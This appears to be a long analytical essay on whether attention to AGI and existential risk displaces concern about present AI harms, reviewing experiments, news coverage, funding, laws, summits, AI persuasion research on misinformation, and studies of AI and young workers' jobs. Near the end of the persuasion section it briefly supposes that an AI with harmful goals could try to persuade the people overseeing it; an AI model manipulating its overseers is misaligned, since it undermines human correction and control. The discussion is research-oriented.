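| Impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with the usual cutoff of 0.05, about three of those would look significant by chance alone, which the adjusted p-values account for.

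Six of the seven effects are increases, but only the February one clearly survives the adjustment. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post about the experiments, concludes that the existential headlines clearly increased concern about immediate harms, but the June results are too weak to support that conclusion.

The only sign of distraction is a fall of 0.42 points in the May experiment, where people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter less. The fall narrowly missed statistical significance. The June experiment is better evidence because it was larger and each participant rated every statement instead of one per category. Its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.18 to +0.40 for the same effect, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely, though a very small one is still possible.

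In June, participants also thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Yet they rated the impact of both about equally, which is odd because existential harms include the end of humanity. Perhaps people give a high rating to anything very bad. If so, we can't learn much from the ratings about which problem people would tackle first.

The distraction argument is about scarce attention, but participants could rate the risks without choosing between them. A participant could give both kinds of risk a nine and still have time to write to her representative about only one. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings and measured support for a petition in the earlier experiments, but they base their conclusion about distraction on the ratings.

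The experiments also measured the effect of seeing five headlines once. Years of coverage could have a different effect, and newspaper readers' opinions are weak evidence of how a ministry sets its budget. Finally, the headlines warned of catastrophe. A promise that AGI will arrive next year and cure cancer might distract people in a way that a warning doesn't. The group that read about AI's benefits comes closest to testing this, but good news about AI is not a claim that AGI is near.

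Later studies have not filled these gaps. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event with a talk and a two-sided conversation. The audience's median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded development of advanced AI rose from 50% to 70%. A single event can evidently change people's estimates a lot, though an audience with a starting median of 50% is unusual. The published changes are in views on existential risk, so they don't show whether anyone became less concerned about present harms.

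Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long. They blame people's reluctance to think about death, their poor intuition for exponential growth, and the lack of connection to their own lives. If this is right, these messages divert little public effort from other issues, even when they change people's survey answers.

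All this counts against the simplest version of premise 3, in which frightened citizens forget about misinformation and jobs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human-like, accepts the evidence against this version but considers it an open question whether institutions are distracted. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

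### News coverage

Existential risk makes up a small part of newspaper coverage of AI's dangers. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find 16,312 articles that reported negative effects of AI and to sort those effects into categories. An article could belong to several categories.

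| Risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal risks, of which: | 50.6% |
| – economic risks, including job loss | 25.3% |
| – deception and manipulation | 18.5% |
| Legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive risks, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential risks | 7.2% |
| Environmental risks | 1.9% |

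GPT-4o made many mistakes, and Allaham and colleagues kept only the broad categories in which it found at least 70% of the examples that human readers labelled. If it missed 30% of the articles on existential risk and was right about all those it found, the true share would be about 10%, still well below the share for economic risks.

In their companion study of six countries, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, 20.0% of the American articles on harms covered AI safety, failures and limitations, and 19.5% covered misinformation. These figures are a poor comparison of the attention given to advanced AI and to misinformation, because the first category includes ordinary faults as well as extinction. Within it, left-leaning outlets wrote mostly about problems such as chatbots' flimsy safeguards, while right-leaning ones wrote more about AI wiping out humanity. The study also counts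 deliberate disinformation under malicious use, a category that appeared in 31.1% of the American articles.

Neither study covers promises of AGI, because the samples excluded articles that predicted AGI without mentioning any harm. The studies also don't weight articles by prominence, so a front-page story about extinction counts the same as a short item on a biased hiring tool.

Even a perfect count of what newspapers printed wouldn't show what they would have printed without the talk of AGI, but coverage from before the alarm of 2023 could serve as a baseline. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) analyses 208 articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, published in the year before generative AI took off. The newspapers tended to be cautious and concentrated on everyday uses and current effects rather than speculative futures. Their coverage was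 more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors. Someone would have to code later articles in the same way to find out whether current effects now get a smaller share of coverage.

A cautious tone is also poor evidence that newspapers are preoccupied with catastrophe. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared 8,924 articles about AI from news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary lesson, but the gap shrank to 5.0 points after adjusting for the articles' overall negativity. The same outlets were even more negative in articles that weren't about AI. Words distinctive of the North American lessons included "exploitation", "greed" and "bias", which fit present harms at least as well as extinction.

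The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, monitors news reports on AI incidents. It reports that incidents are getting more coverage but have fallen as a share of all AI news, which looks better for the critics. Suppose that newspapers run 1,000 articles on AI in one year, 100 of them about incidents, and 5,000 the next year, 300 of them about incidents. The share has fallen from 10% to 6%, but the number of articles about incidents has tripled. The other 4,700 articles in the second year could be about AGI, or about new products and share prices.

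Coverage of one present harm may also displace coverage of another. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks and privacy. Some themes are gaining visibility, while others get relatively less coverage than before. A critic who notices that one harm is getting less coverage would need to check whether another present harm has displaced it before blaming attention to AGI.

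### Searches, grants and research

One of the first attempts to check the distraction argument against data, in late 2023, included an analysis of Google searches. The analysis used a statistical model of roughly this form:

interest in a topic = a + b × (interest in existential risk) + c × (interest in AI) + other causes

The topics were present harms and the people and organisations that work on them. If existential risk distracts people from a topic, searches for that topic should fall when searches about existential risk rise. For most topics, the change was too close to zero to distinguish from no effect. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright and 0.1 in searches for "AI ethics", but a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI.

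These estimates depend on the "other causes" of interest in existential risk and in the topic being unrelated, which is doubtful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes a similar point in response to critics who say existential-risk talk fuels hype and investment. It offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT increased interest and investment in AI, which then made more people worry about existential risk. A model that controls only for general interest in AI may miss part of an influence like ChatGPT's.

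Searches for people are also hard to interpret. Searches for Emily Bender rose with searches about existential risk, but possibly because journalists kept quoting her attacks on the idea. A reader who looks her up after such an article is paying attention to the dispute and may learn nothing about misinformation. Critics like her also seem to have gained Twitter followers faster during the alarm in 2023, but that measure has the same problem.

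Grants are closer to what critics worry about. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after months of headlines about extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Its support for DAIR, the institute Timnit Gebru founded, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms, but did not say over how many years.

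So the alarm of 2023 did not cause a sudden collapse in funding for these groups. But foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so some of this money may reflect earlier priorities. The figures also cover only two well-known groups and leave out government research budgets. The grants might have grown even faster without the alarm, or the alarm might have led foundations to think that AI in general deserved more money.

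The source of the money also matters, since a donor who cares only about human extinction would not otherwise have paid for work on biased software. The most useful figures would therefore show how funders that support both kinds of work, such as national research councils, divided their AI budgets before and after 2023.

OpenAI's writing gives the critics some support. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) counts words in 424 of the company's web articles and 180 of its publications from 2015 to 2025. "Safety" and "risk" dominate, and their use in the web articles rose sharply after 2022. "Ethics" is rare, but it was already rare before 2022, so the rise of "safety" can't have displaced much of it. A company can also discuss bias or abusive content as safety issues, and a count of single words would miss this.

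Experts do not seem to have lost interest in present harms either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 risks worried them most for 2025 to 2030. If they had chosen at random, each risk would have been picked by about 12.5% of them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5%, disinformation with 22.1%, and the loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous AI capabilities, tied at 21.6%. Two of the top five risks are about what people believe, and an expert could choose both of them along with dangerous capabilities.

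### Laws

The first big policy test of whether attention is diverted came in October 2023, when President Biden issued an executive order on AI. It covered advanced models as well as bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that month that talk of hypothetical harms shifts "valuable resources and legislative attention". She nevertheless called the order "quite comprehensive".

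Arvind Narayanan, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, has since said he was wrong about the distraction argument. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes him distinguishing two versions of it, one about individual opinions and one about the coalitions that lobby governments. He thinks events have supported neither. In his view, campaigners for AI safety and campaigners for AI ethics have often helped each other since the Biden order, though they are generally unwilling to work together. Both groups also lost when President Trump rescinded the order.

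The same blog post claims that the diversion runs the other way, because hostility to AI "ethics" has made the Trump administration hostile to the word "safety" as well. It gives no systematic evidence, but the claim is no less plausible than the usual one, and the experiments on headlines don't settle which is right.

Lawmakers acted on both present harms and advanced AI in 2025 and 2026, so AGI did not push present harms off the agenda altogether. The European Union banned AI-generated intimate imagery from 2 December 2026, and California passed a law on firing decisions made by AI alone. To address advanced AI, New York passed the RAISE Act and Illinois passed SB 315, while the White House and leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord in September 2026.

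But the two laws on present harms are narrow. One bans sexual images but doesn't address false news stories, and the other limits who may decide to fire a worker but doesn't stop a manager from replacing her with software. Critics could fairly say that legislators dealt with the easy cases and left misinformation and job loss alone. That doesn't show that talk of AGI was the reason, since legislators also face lobbying, disputes over free speech and doubt about what would work.

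The accord suggests how attention could be diverted. If companies offer voluntary promises about advanced AI, a government may feel it has dealt with AI and drop binding rules on other harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* accepts that executives could distract from current harms by resisting regulation while recommending self-regulation. It adds that talk of existential risk could also distract from those harms to some extent if it is very abstract, deals only with systems that don't exist and explicitly plays down current harms.

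Incidents like the attack on Hugging Face also blur the division between the two kinds of law.

### The AI summits

The first international AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, is probably the critics' best example. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth had to cover democracy, civil rights, fairness and equality. A two-day meeting has room for only a few roundtables, so in this case the subjects did compete for attention.

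The summit's British organisers said they did not mean to play down misinformation, bias or mass automation, but thought existing international talks and national governments could handle those better. There is some sense in this, since a single country can regulate its employers but can't protect itself alone from a dangerous model built abroad. Without the alarm about advanced AI, there might also have been no summit, and so no roundtable on present harms.

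Later summits focused less on catastrophe. The Seoul summit in May 2024 added innovation and inclusivity to safety. The Paris summit in February 2025 gave the future of work its own theme, alongside innovation and AI in the public interest. JD Vance, the American vice president, said there that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The Delhi summit in February 2026 used the slogan "People, Planet, Progress" and concentrated on development and access to AI.

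As warnings about AGI receded from the summit agendas, present harms gained some of the space, especially harms related to work, but much of it went to investment and economic growth. If the warnings had been the main thing keeping present harms off the agenda, those harms should have gained most of the space. Promises about AI may therefore have drawn more attention away from present harms than warnings did, although the host countries also had their own reasons for wanting a different kind of summit.

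### The comparison that would settle it

A parliament can pass laws on both AGI and present harms even if attention to AGI displaced some laws on present harms. One that passed two laws on present harms might have passed four if its members had never heard of AGI. To find out, researchers would need to compare legislatures that were similar except in how much they heard about AGI.

Suppose that two groups of American states each hold an average of 10 hours of hearings a year on present harms. AGI then becomes a major topic in the first group but not in the second. Hearings on present harms rise to 14 hours in the first group and 18 in the second. The estimated effect of the talk about AGI is

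(14 − 10) − (18 − 10) = −4 hours.

Comparing the two groups suggests that the first spent four fewer hours a year on present harms than it otherwise would have. A simple count would not show this loss, because attention to present harms rose in both groups. If hearings in the second group had risen only to 12 hours, the estimate would be a gain of two hours, which would suggest that talk of AGI had increased attention to present harms.

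This method assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That could easily be false, because states where legislators hear most about AGI may also be the ones where AI companies lobby hardest against regulation. Researchers could reduce the problem by comparing states with similar industries and similar trends before 2023. They could also trace failed bills on misinformation and job loss, and ask the sponsors and committee staff whether legislators took up a bill on advanced AI instead.

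## Misinformation as a present harm of AI

The distraction argument holds only if present harms are more certain or more urgent than anything AGI might do. Whether this is true of misinformation depends on which part of the problem someone means. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not the person spreading it knows it is false. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads to deceive. To change an election result with misinformation, someone has to produce it, get it to voters, and change what they believe or how they vote. Misinformation could also do damage without changing any votes, by making people doubt true content.

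### Producing false content

AI has made false content cheaper to produce. In January 2024 a robocall imitated President Biden's voice, and the New Orleans magician who made the audio said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. The consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges.

AI can also write whole news stories. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Real outlets published some of them before OpenAI stopped the operation. Ahmed's team at the Brennan Center also tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories,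 but most couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own, so a voter who asks a chatbot whether a picture is real may get the wrong answer.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that it matters less that AI makes false content cheaper if such content was already cheap. Their *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reviews every case in a database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. Half of the cases weren't deceptive. For each of the other 39, they estimated the cost of making similar content without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. According to Reason, the cost was never more than a few hundred dollars, and one video in the database turned out to show a hired actor and involve no AI. They conclude that demand for misinformation explains more than supply does. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces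 of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) also found that deceptive deepfakes are only a fraction of the political deepfakes online.

Kapoor and Narayanan's estimates are for single items, though. Saving $200 on one video hardly matters to a campaign, but saving it on 10,000 videos comes to $2 million. AI can also hold thousands of conversations at once, which would otherwise take an enormous staff. Kapoor and Narayanan's review is good evidence about the deepfakes of 2024 but weaker evidence about uses of AI that depend on volume.

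### Reaching people

In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They considered whether AI would increase the quantity, quality and personalisation of misinformation. Better quality may conflict with a producer's other aims, such as looking authentic, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*. AI also does little to improve the systems that deliver personalised messages, and most people don't pay attention to such messages.

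Later evidence mostly supports them on how much attention misinformation gets. VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election* reports that the Alan Turing Institute found only 27 viral pieces of AI-generated content during the 2024 European elections, and that the people who saw them already tended to agree with them. Before the American midterms of November 2026, the analysis firm Graphika followed three China-linked groups of accounts on X. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that most of the attention these groups got came from their own circles.

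The invented Iranian reporters got around this obstacle by reaching the readers of real outlets. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that small operations usually fail to find an audience but can have more effect if influencers or politicians share their content.

American campaigns simply bought an audience. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted ads that campaigns had made or enhanced with AI:

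| Date of count | Ads identified | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| Last weekend before the 3 November election | Close to 300 | Over $187 million |

The figure for 2024 was about $50,000. These are minimum counts, because campaigns can use AI undetected. Some of the growth may come from closer tracking. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports that 69% of the ads in the September count had no AI disclaimer.

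An ad that uses AI isn't necessarily misinformation. One showed the Michigan Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed and other Democrats in ancient Greek armour inside a Trojan horse, which was clearly not a real event. Another showed a realistic AI-generated image of El-Sayed laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". The spending totals include both kinds of ad, so they don't show how much was spent on deceiving people.

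### Changing minds in experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of AI persuasion so far. The researchers had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Talking with a model changed people's views 41–52% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. Of the eight instructions tested on the models, the most persuasive was to supply facts and evidence, which shifted views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be persuasive. Personalising the argument added less than half a point on average, which supports Simon, Altay and Mercier's doubts about personalisation.

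In a later series of experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people, analysing 18,978 conversations. Participants weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The best-paid human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with control (points) |
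|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

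A model can persuade people with true statements, so persuasion isn't necessarily misinformation. In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the models' factual claims were accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 78% of claims were accurate under other instructions, but only 62% were when it was told to supply information. The false claims don't seem to cause the persuasion, because telling a model to fabricate evidence increased its false claims without making it significantly more persuasive.

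The newer experiments give more reason to worry about accuracy. The number of claims a persuader made predicted the change in attitudes better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also barely noticed falsehoods. Their feeling that the persuader had lied had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of its claims that were inaccurate. An honest campaign can therefore benefit from AI as much as a dishonest one, but audiences hardly penalize the dishonest one for its false claims.

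Warning people about AI-generated misinformation beforehand may not help much. In two experiments with 1,223 participants, *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* found that a misleading AI-written article influenced readers' reasoning regardless of whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. A warning about AI lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence. A correction after they read the article reduced its influence, but only a warning and a correction together removed it completely.

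AI can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in total. A conversation with an AI made participants more likely to sign a real petition, by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The models and instructions that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. Attitudes changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. A campaign might therefore gain more by using AI to mobilise its supporters than to persuade its opponents.

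### From a conversation to an election

These experiments paid people to take part, whereas an election campaign first has to get voters' attention. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) separate receiving a message from accepting it. Once people received the message, chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign ads. Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48–74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaigning. But they judged ordinary campaigning much easier to scale up, because it is hard to get large numbers of voters to talk with a political chatbot. The chatbots in their study were older than those that beat the debaters, so the cost may have fallen since, but campaigns would still have to get voters to talk with the newer chatbots.

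Changes in attitude also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations about policy. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

A rough calculation shows how much reach and forgetting matter. The average effect across an electorate is

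share of voters reached × immediate shift × share of the shift that lasts.

Suppose a campaign gets 2% of voters into a conversation and shifts their agreement by 12.9 points. In the 2025 study, roughly 40% of the effect remained after a month, so the average shift across all voters would then be 0.02 × 12.9 × 0.4, or about 0.1 points. Even if each point of agreement were worth a point of vote share, that would be around 1,000 votes in an electorate of a million. If the conversations took place ten months before the election and 14% of the effect remained, it would be about 360 votes. Either number could decide only a very close race.

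The assumption about vote share is generous. Most participants were discussing policies on which they could easily change their minds, whereas many voters choose a candidate out of long-standing party loyalty. Rival campaigns can also use the same models, and their effects would partly cancel out. But many people already talk to chatbots about politics without being persuaded to by a campaign. If a company or a government made a popular chatbot favour one side, it could repeatedly reach far more than 2% of voters.

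### The 2026 midterms

The 2026 midterms were the first large test of AI advertising in an American election. More than 90% of the money spent on AI ads supported Republicans, many of whom lost, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). The Democrats El-Sayed and James Talarico won in Michigan and Texas. Talarico beat Ken Paxton, whose campaign had released an AI video of Talarico defacing a Bible with a crayon.

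These results don't show that the ads had no effect. The Democrats won a landslide that many polls had predicted, and an ad could have cut a candidate's losing margin from six points to five without changing the outcome. Nor does a win show that an ad worked. Paxton won the Republican primary, where an ad supporting him showed his rival, Senator John Cornyn, dancing with a Democrat, but he might have won without it. To measure the effect, a campaign would have to show an AI ad in some randomly chosen areas and an ordinary ad in others, and compare the votes.

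Campaign strategists plausibly suggest that the ads might have failed because many were too absurd to believe. One voter in Dallas remembered thinking "this is so clearly fake" but couldn't recall any details. But Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, expects that by 2028 viewers won't be able to tell AI ads from others.

The ads were also one-way videos, and the experiments found that conversation persuades people more than a fixed message does. Some campaigns and covert operations now reportedly use AI to exchange text messages with voters. How the video ads fared is poor evidence of how well these exchanges work.

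American intelligence agencies found that Russia, Iran and others had tried to influence voters, but their efforts appeared minimal overall. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, warned that some operations may come to light only later. Some operations also had aims that the election result can't measure. Most of the fabricated Iranian stories were about relations between the United States and Iran, and a Russian operation called Doppelgänger targeted American, Israeli and French elections at the same time.

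### Trust in true content

Saifuddin Ahmed thinks the bigger danger is that fakes slowly erode trust in institutions. Once people know AI can fake a video, a politician caught on camera can claim the recording is fake. This damage wouldn't show up in election results.

Deepfakes could plausibly make people distrust genuine footage, but the available evidence is mostly expert opinion. A survey by a centre at the University of California San Diego found that about 61% of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the midterms. Republicans were somewhat more worried than Democrats (66% and 58%), though their own side had paid for most of the AI ads. The survey measured worry about deepfakes, which could be high even if people still believed genuine footage. A better test would show people real and fake videos year after year and record whether they reject more of the real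 ones. Even then, researchers would have to separate the effect of AI from other causes of distrust, such as politicians' attacks on the press.

Warnings about AI could add to the problem if they also make people suspicious of accurate reporting. In the experiments on the misleading article, the warning made people more suspicious of AI-generated information but did not protect them from the article itself.

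### Persuasion and progress towards AGI

None of this requires AGI. The magician made his fake Biden audio with tools from early 2024. Hackenburg and colleagues also made a small, freely available model more persuasive by having it write at least 12 possible replies at each turn and using a second model to pick the one most likely to change the participant's mind. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, at least as high as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Limits on the most advanced models would do little to stop someone from using a small one this way.

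Progress in general-purpose AI is still likely to make the problem worse. Across the models in the 2025 study, each tenfold increase in training computing power was associated with a 1.6-point gain in persuasion. The relationship was unreliable among companies' own models, which differ in how their developers train them after the initial stage. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, more than the gain expected from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Persuasiveness therefore depends heavily on what developers train a model to do, and a more capable model won't automatically be more persuasive.

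Better AI could also help misinformation reach more people, which seems to be the main obstacle now. A more capable AI agent might run convincing accounts for months and build up the following that most covert operations lack. People who expect rapid progress towards AGI therefore have a reason to expect more harm from misinformation. Critics who think progress is stalling need another reason to predict a large increase in harm, such as wider use of existing models.

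Persuasion also matters to people who worry about advanced AI escaping human control. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an AI with harmful goals could try to persuade the people responsible for overseeing it. Research on how to detect and resist AI persuasion would be useful against both misinformation and loss of control.

### When alarm about misinformation is hype

Alarm about misinformation can also exceed the evidence. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world and said AI was amplifying it. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) recalls that many people expected that year's presidential contest to be the "first AI election", and it issues a similar warning about the midterms. But the security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI did not drive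 two of the main false stories in the final weeks of the 2024 campaign, one claiming that immigrants were eating people's pets and the other about the government's response to two hurricanes.

Anyone who blames AGI hype for distracting people should also consider whether alarm about AI fakes distracts them from lies that people make up and politicians repeat. In *Generative AI and elections*, Simon and Altay argue that people should worry more about humans than about AI systems. The claim that alarm about AI fakes is a distraction needs the same kind of evidence as the claim about AGI hype, since concern about deepfakes might also make people more careful about falsehoods in general.

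Misinformation best supports the distraction argument when the claim is modest. The fake video of El-Sayed has already wronged him, whether or not it changed any votes. Nobody has shown that AI misinformation is deciding national elections or destroying public trust, which would be a much larger harm. Predicting that it will do so means extrapolating from abilities that researchers have measured to effects that they haven't, much as forecasts of AGI within a few years do. The certainty of the smaller harm therefore doesn't show that the larger one is more certain than AGI.

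Precautions may have helped keep the midterms quiet, so the warnings could still have been right. The American government cut back its election protection teams in 2025, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta set up units to watch for harmful content, and OpenAI caught the Iranian operation. Saifuddin Ahmed told CNA that it was too early to say whether the safeguards had worked, and that researchers depend on social media companies for the data they would need to find out.

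## Job loss as a present harm of AI

People who say AI is taking jobs may mean several things. AI may take over some of a worker's tasks while she keeps her job, her employer may cut the job, or the employer may keep her but hire fewer new people. It may also be that more people want work and can't find it, which is what the unemployment rate measures. Each of these can happen without the others, and researchers who disagree about whether AI is already causing job loss have often measured different outcomes.

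### From faster work to fewer jobs

Suppose a firm has 100 employees and AI lets each of them do 30% more work. If customers want exactly as much as before, the firm needs only 100/1.3, or about 77 people. But the work is now cheaper, and if the firm lowers its prices, customers may buy more. How much more depends on the elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If wages are the firm's only cost and it passes on the whole saving, it needs

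100 × 1.3^(e − 1)

employees.

| Elasticity of demand | Sales (100 before AI) | Employees needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 77 |
| 0.5 | 114 | 88 |
| 1 | 130 | 100 |
| 2 | 169 | 130 |

The same gain in productivity can therefore destroy 23 jobs or create 30. Similarly, *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) argues that faster drafting and analysis may lead a bank to shrink its junior teams, or to keep them and have them do more or deeper work.

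A firm that needs fewer people doesn't have to dismiss anyone. If ten employees leave in a normal year, the firm can shrink from 100 to 77 in a little over two years by not replacing them. It has no layoffs to announce, and the loss falls on the people it would otherwise have hired, many of them young.

### How researchers measure exposure to AI

An occupation's exposure to AI is an estimate of how much of its work AI could do or speed up. Estimates usually start with O*NET, an American database of the tasks in each occupation. Eloundou and colleagues produced a widely used measure by having GPT-4 rate these tasks. A task counts fully if an LLM alone could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality, and counts half if that would also require extra software. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, four of the first kind and two of the second, would score (4 + 0.5 × 2)/10,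 or 50%.

This measures what AI could do, whether or not anybody uses it. Anthropic's Economic Index instead counts how often people use Claude for each task, and separates cases where Claude does the task from cases where it helps a person do it. These data are closer to actual practice, but they cover only one company's users.

Researchers then match the scores with employment records, as Brookings describes, and check whether exposed occupations have done worse. But exposed occupations also differ from the rest in other ways. They are mostly office jobs, employ more graduates, and more often allow work from home. Anything else that hurt office work after 2022 could therefore look like an effect of AI.

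### The gap among young workers

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. Its main sample follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compare employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

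By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grown about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. More experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose about 6%, and even in the most exposed group it rose about 4%, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job loss.

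The gap among young workers is still growing. Earlier versions of the study reported gaps of 13% and then 16%, but they used a different method. By the current method, the gap was 15% in July 2025.

The fall in young workers' employment in the jobs most exposed to AI comes from reduced hiring. Young workers in these jobs became less likely to leave or lose them after 2022, and their departure rate fell at least as much as in the least exposed jobs. If firms had been replacing their young staff with AI, departures from exposed jobs should have risen.

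Two further results suggest that AI is a cause. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people mainly have Claude do tasks for them, while there was no such pattern in occupations where people mainly use Claude for help. The decline was steepest in the states that use Claude most relative to the size of their workforce.

But the result is considerably weaker after adjusting for education. Without any adjustments, employment growth for young workers was 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed group than in the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the difference to 9 points, and also adjusting for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that education may be part of how AI reduces young workers' employment, because LLMs are best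 at the written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach. If so, adjusting for education removes some of the effect they are trying to measure. They treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as a range.

Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was about 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 in a large national government survey. The gaps are similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and differ mostly in education, health and public administration. The 19% figure may therefore describe young people in corporate offices fairly well, but it shouldn't be applied to all young Americans. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause.

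### Remote work and interest rates

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that working from home is responsible for much of the fall in junior hiring. The paper uses data on 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Exposure to AI and suitability for remote work each predict a fall in junior hiring when looked at separately. When the paper estimates both effects together, the effect of remote work remains, while the effect of AI shrinks sharply and often can't be distinguished from zero.

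Remote work could plausibly reduce junior hiring. Beginners need more supervision than experienced staff and learn by watching colleagues, as The Irish Times (2026) explains, and both are harder from home. The timing also fits, since the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT existed, as the Harvard economist David Deming notes in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York attributes 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since the pandemic to remote work, The Daily Upside reports. The economist Joshua Mask found that new workers in occupations exposed to remote work earn less than others, but found no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI, according to Temple University (2026).

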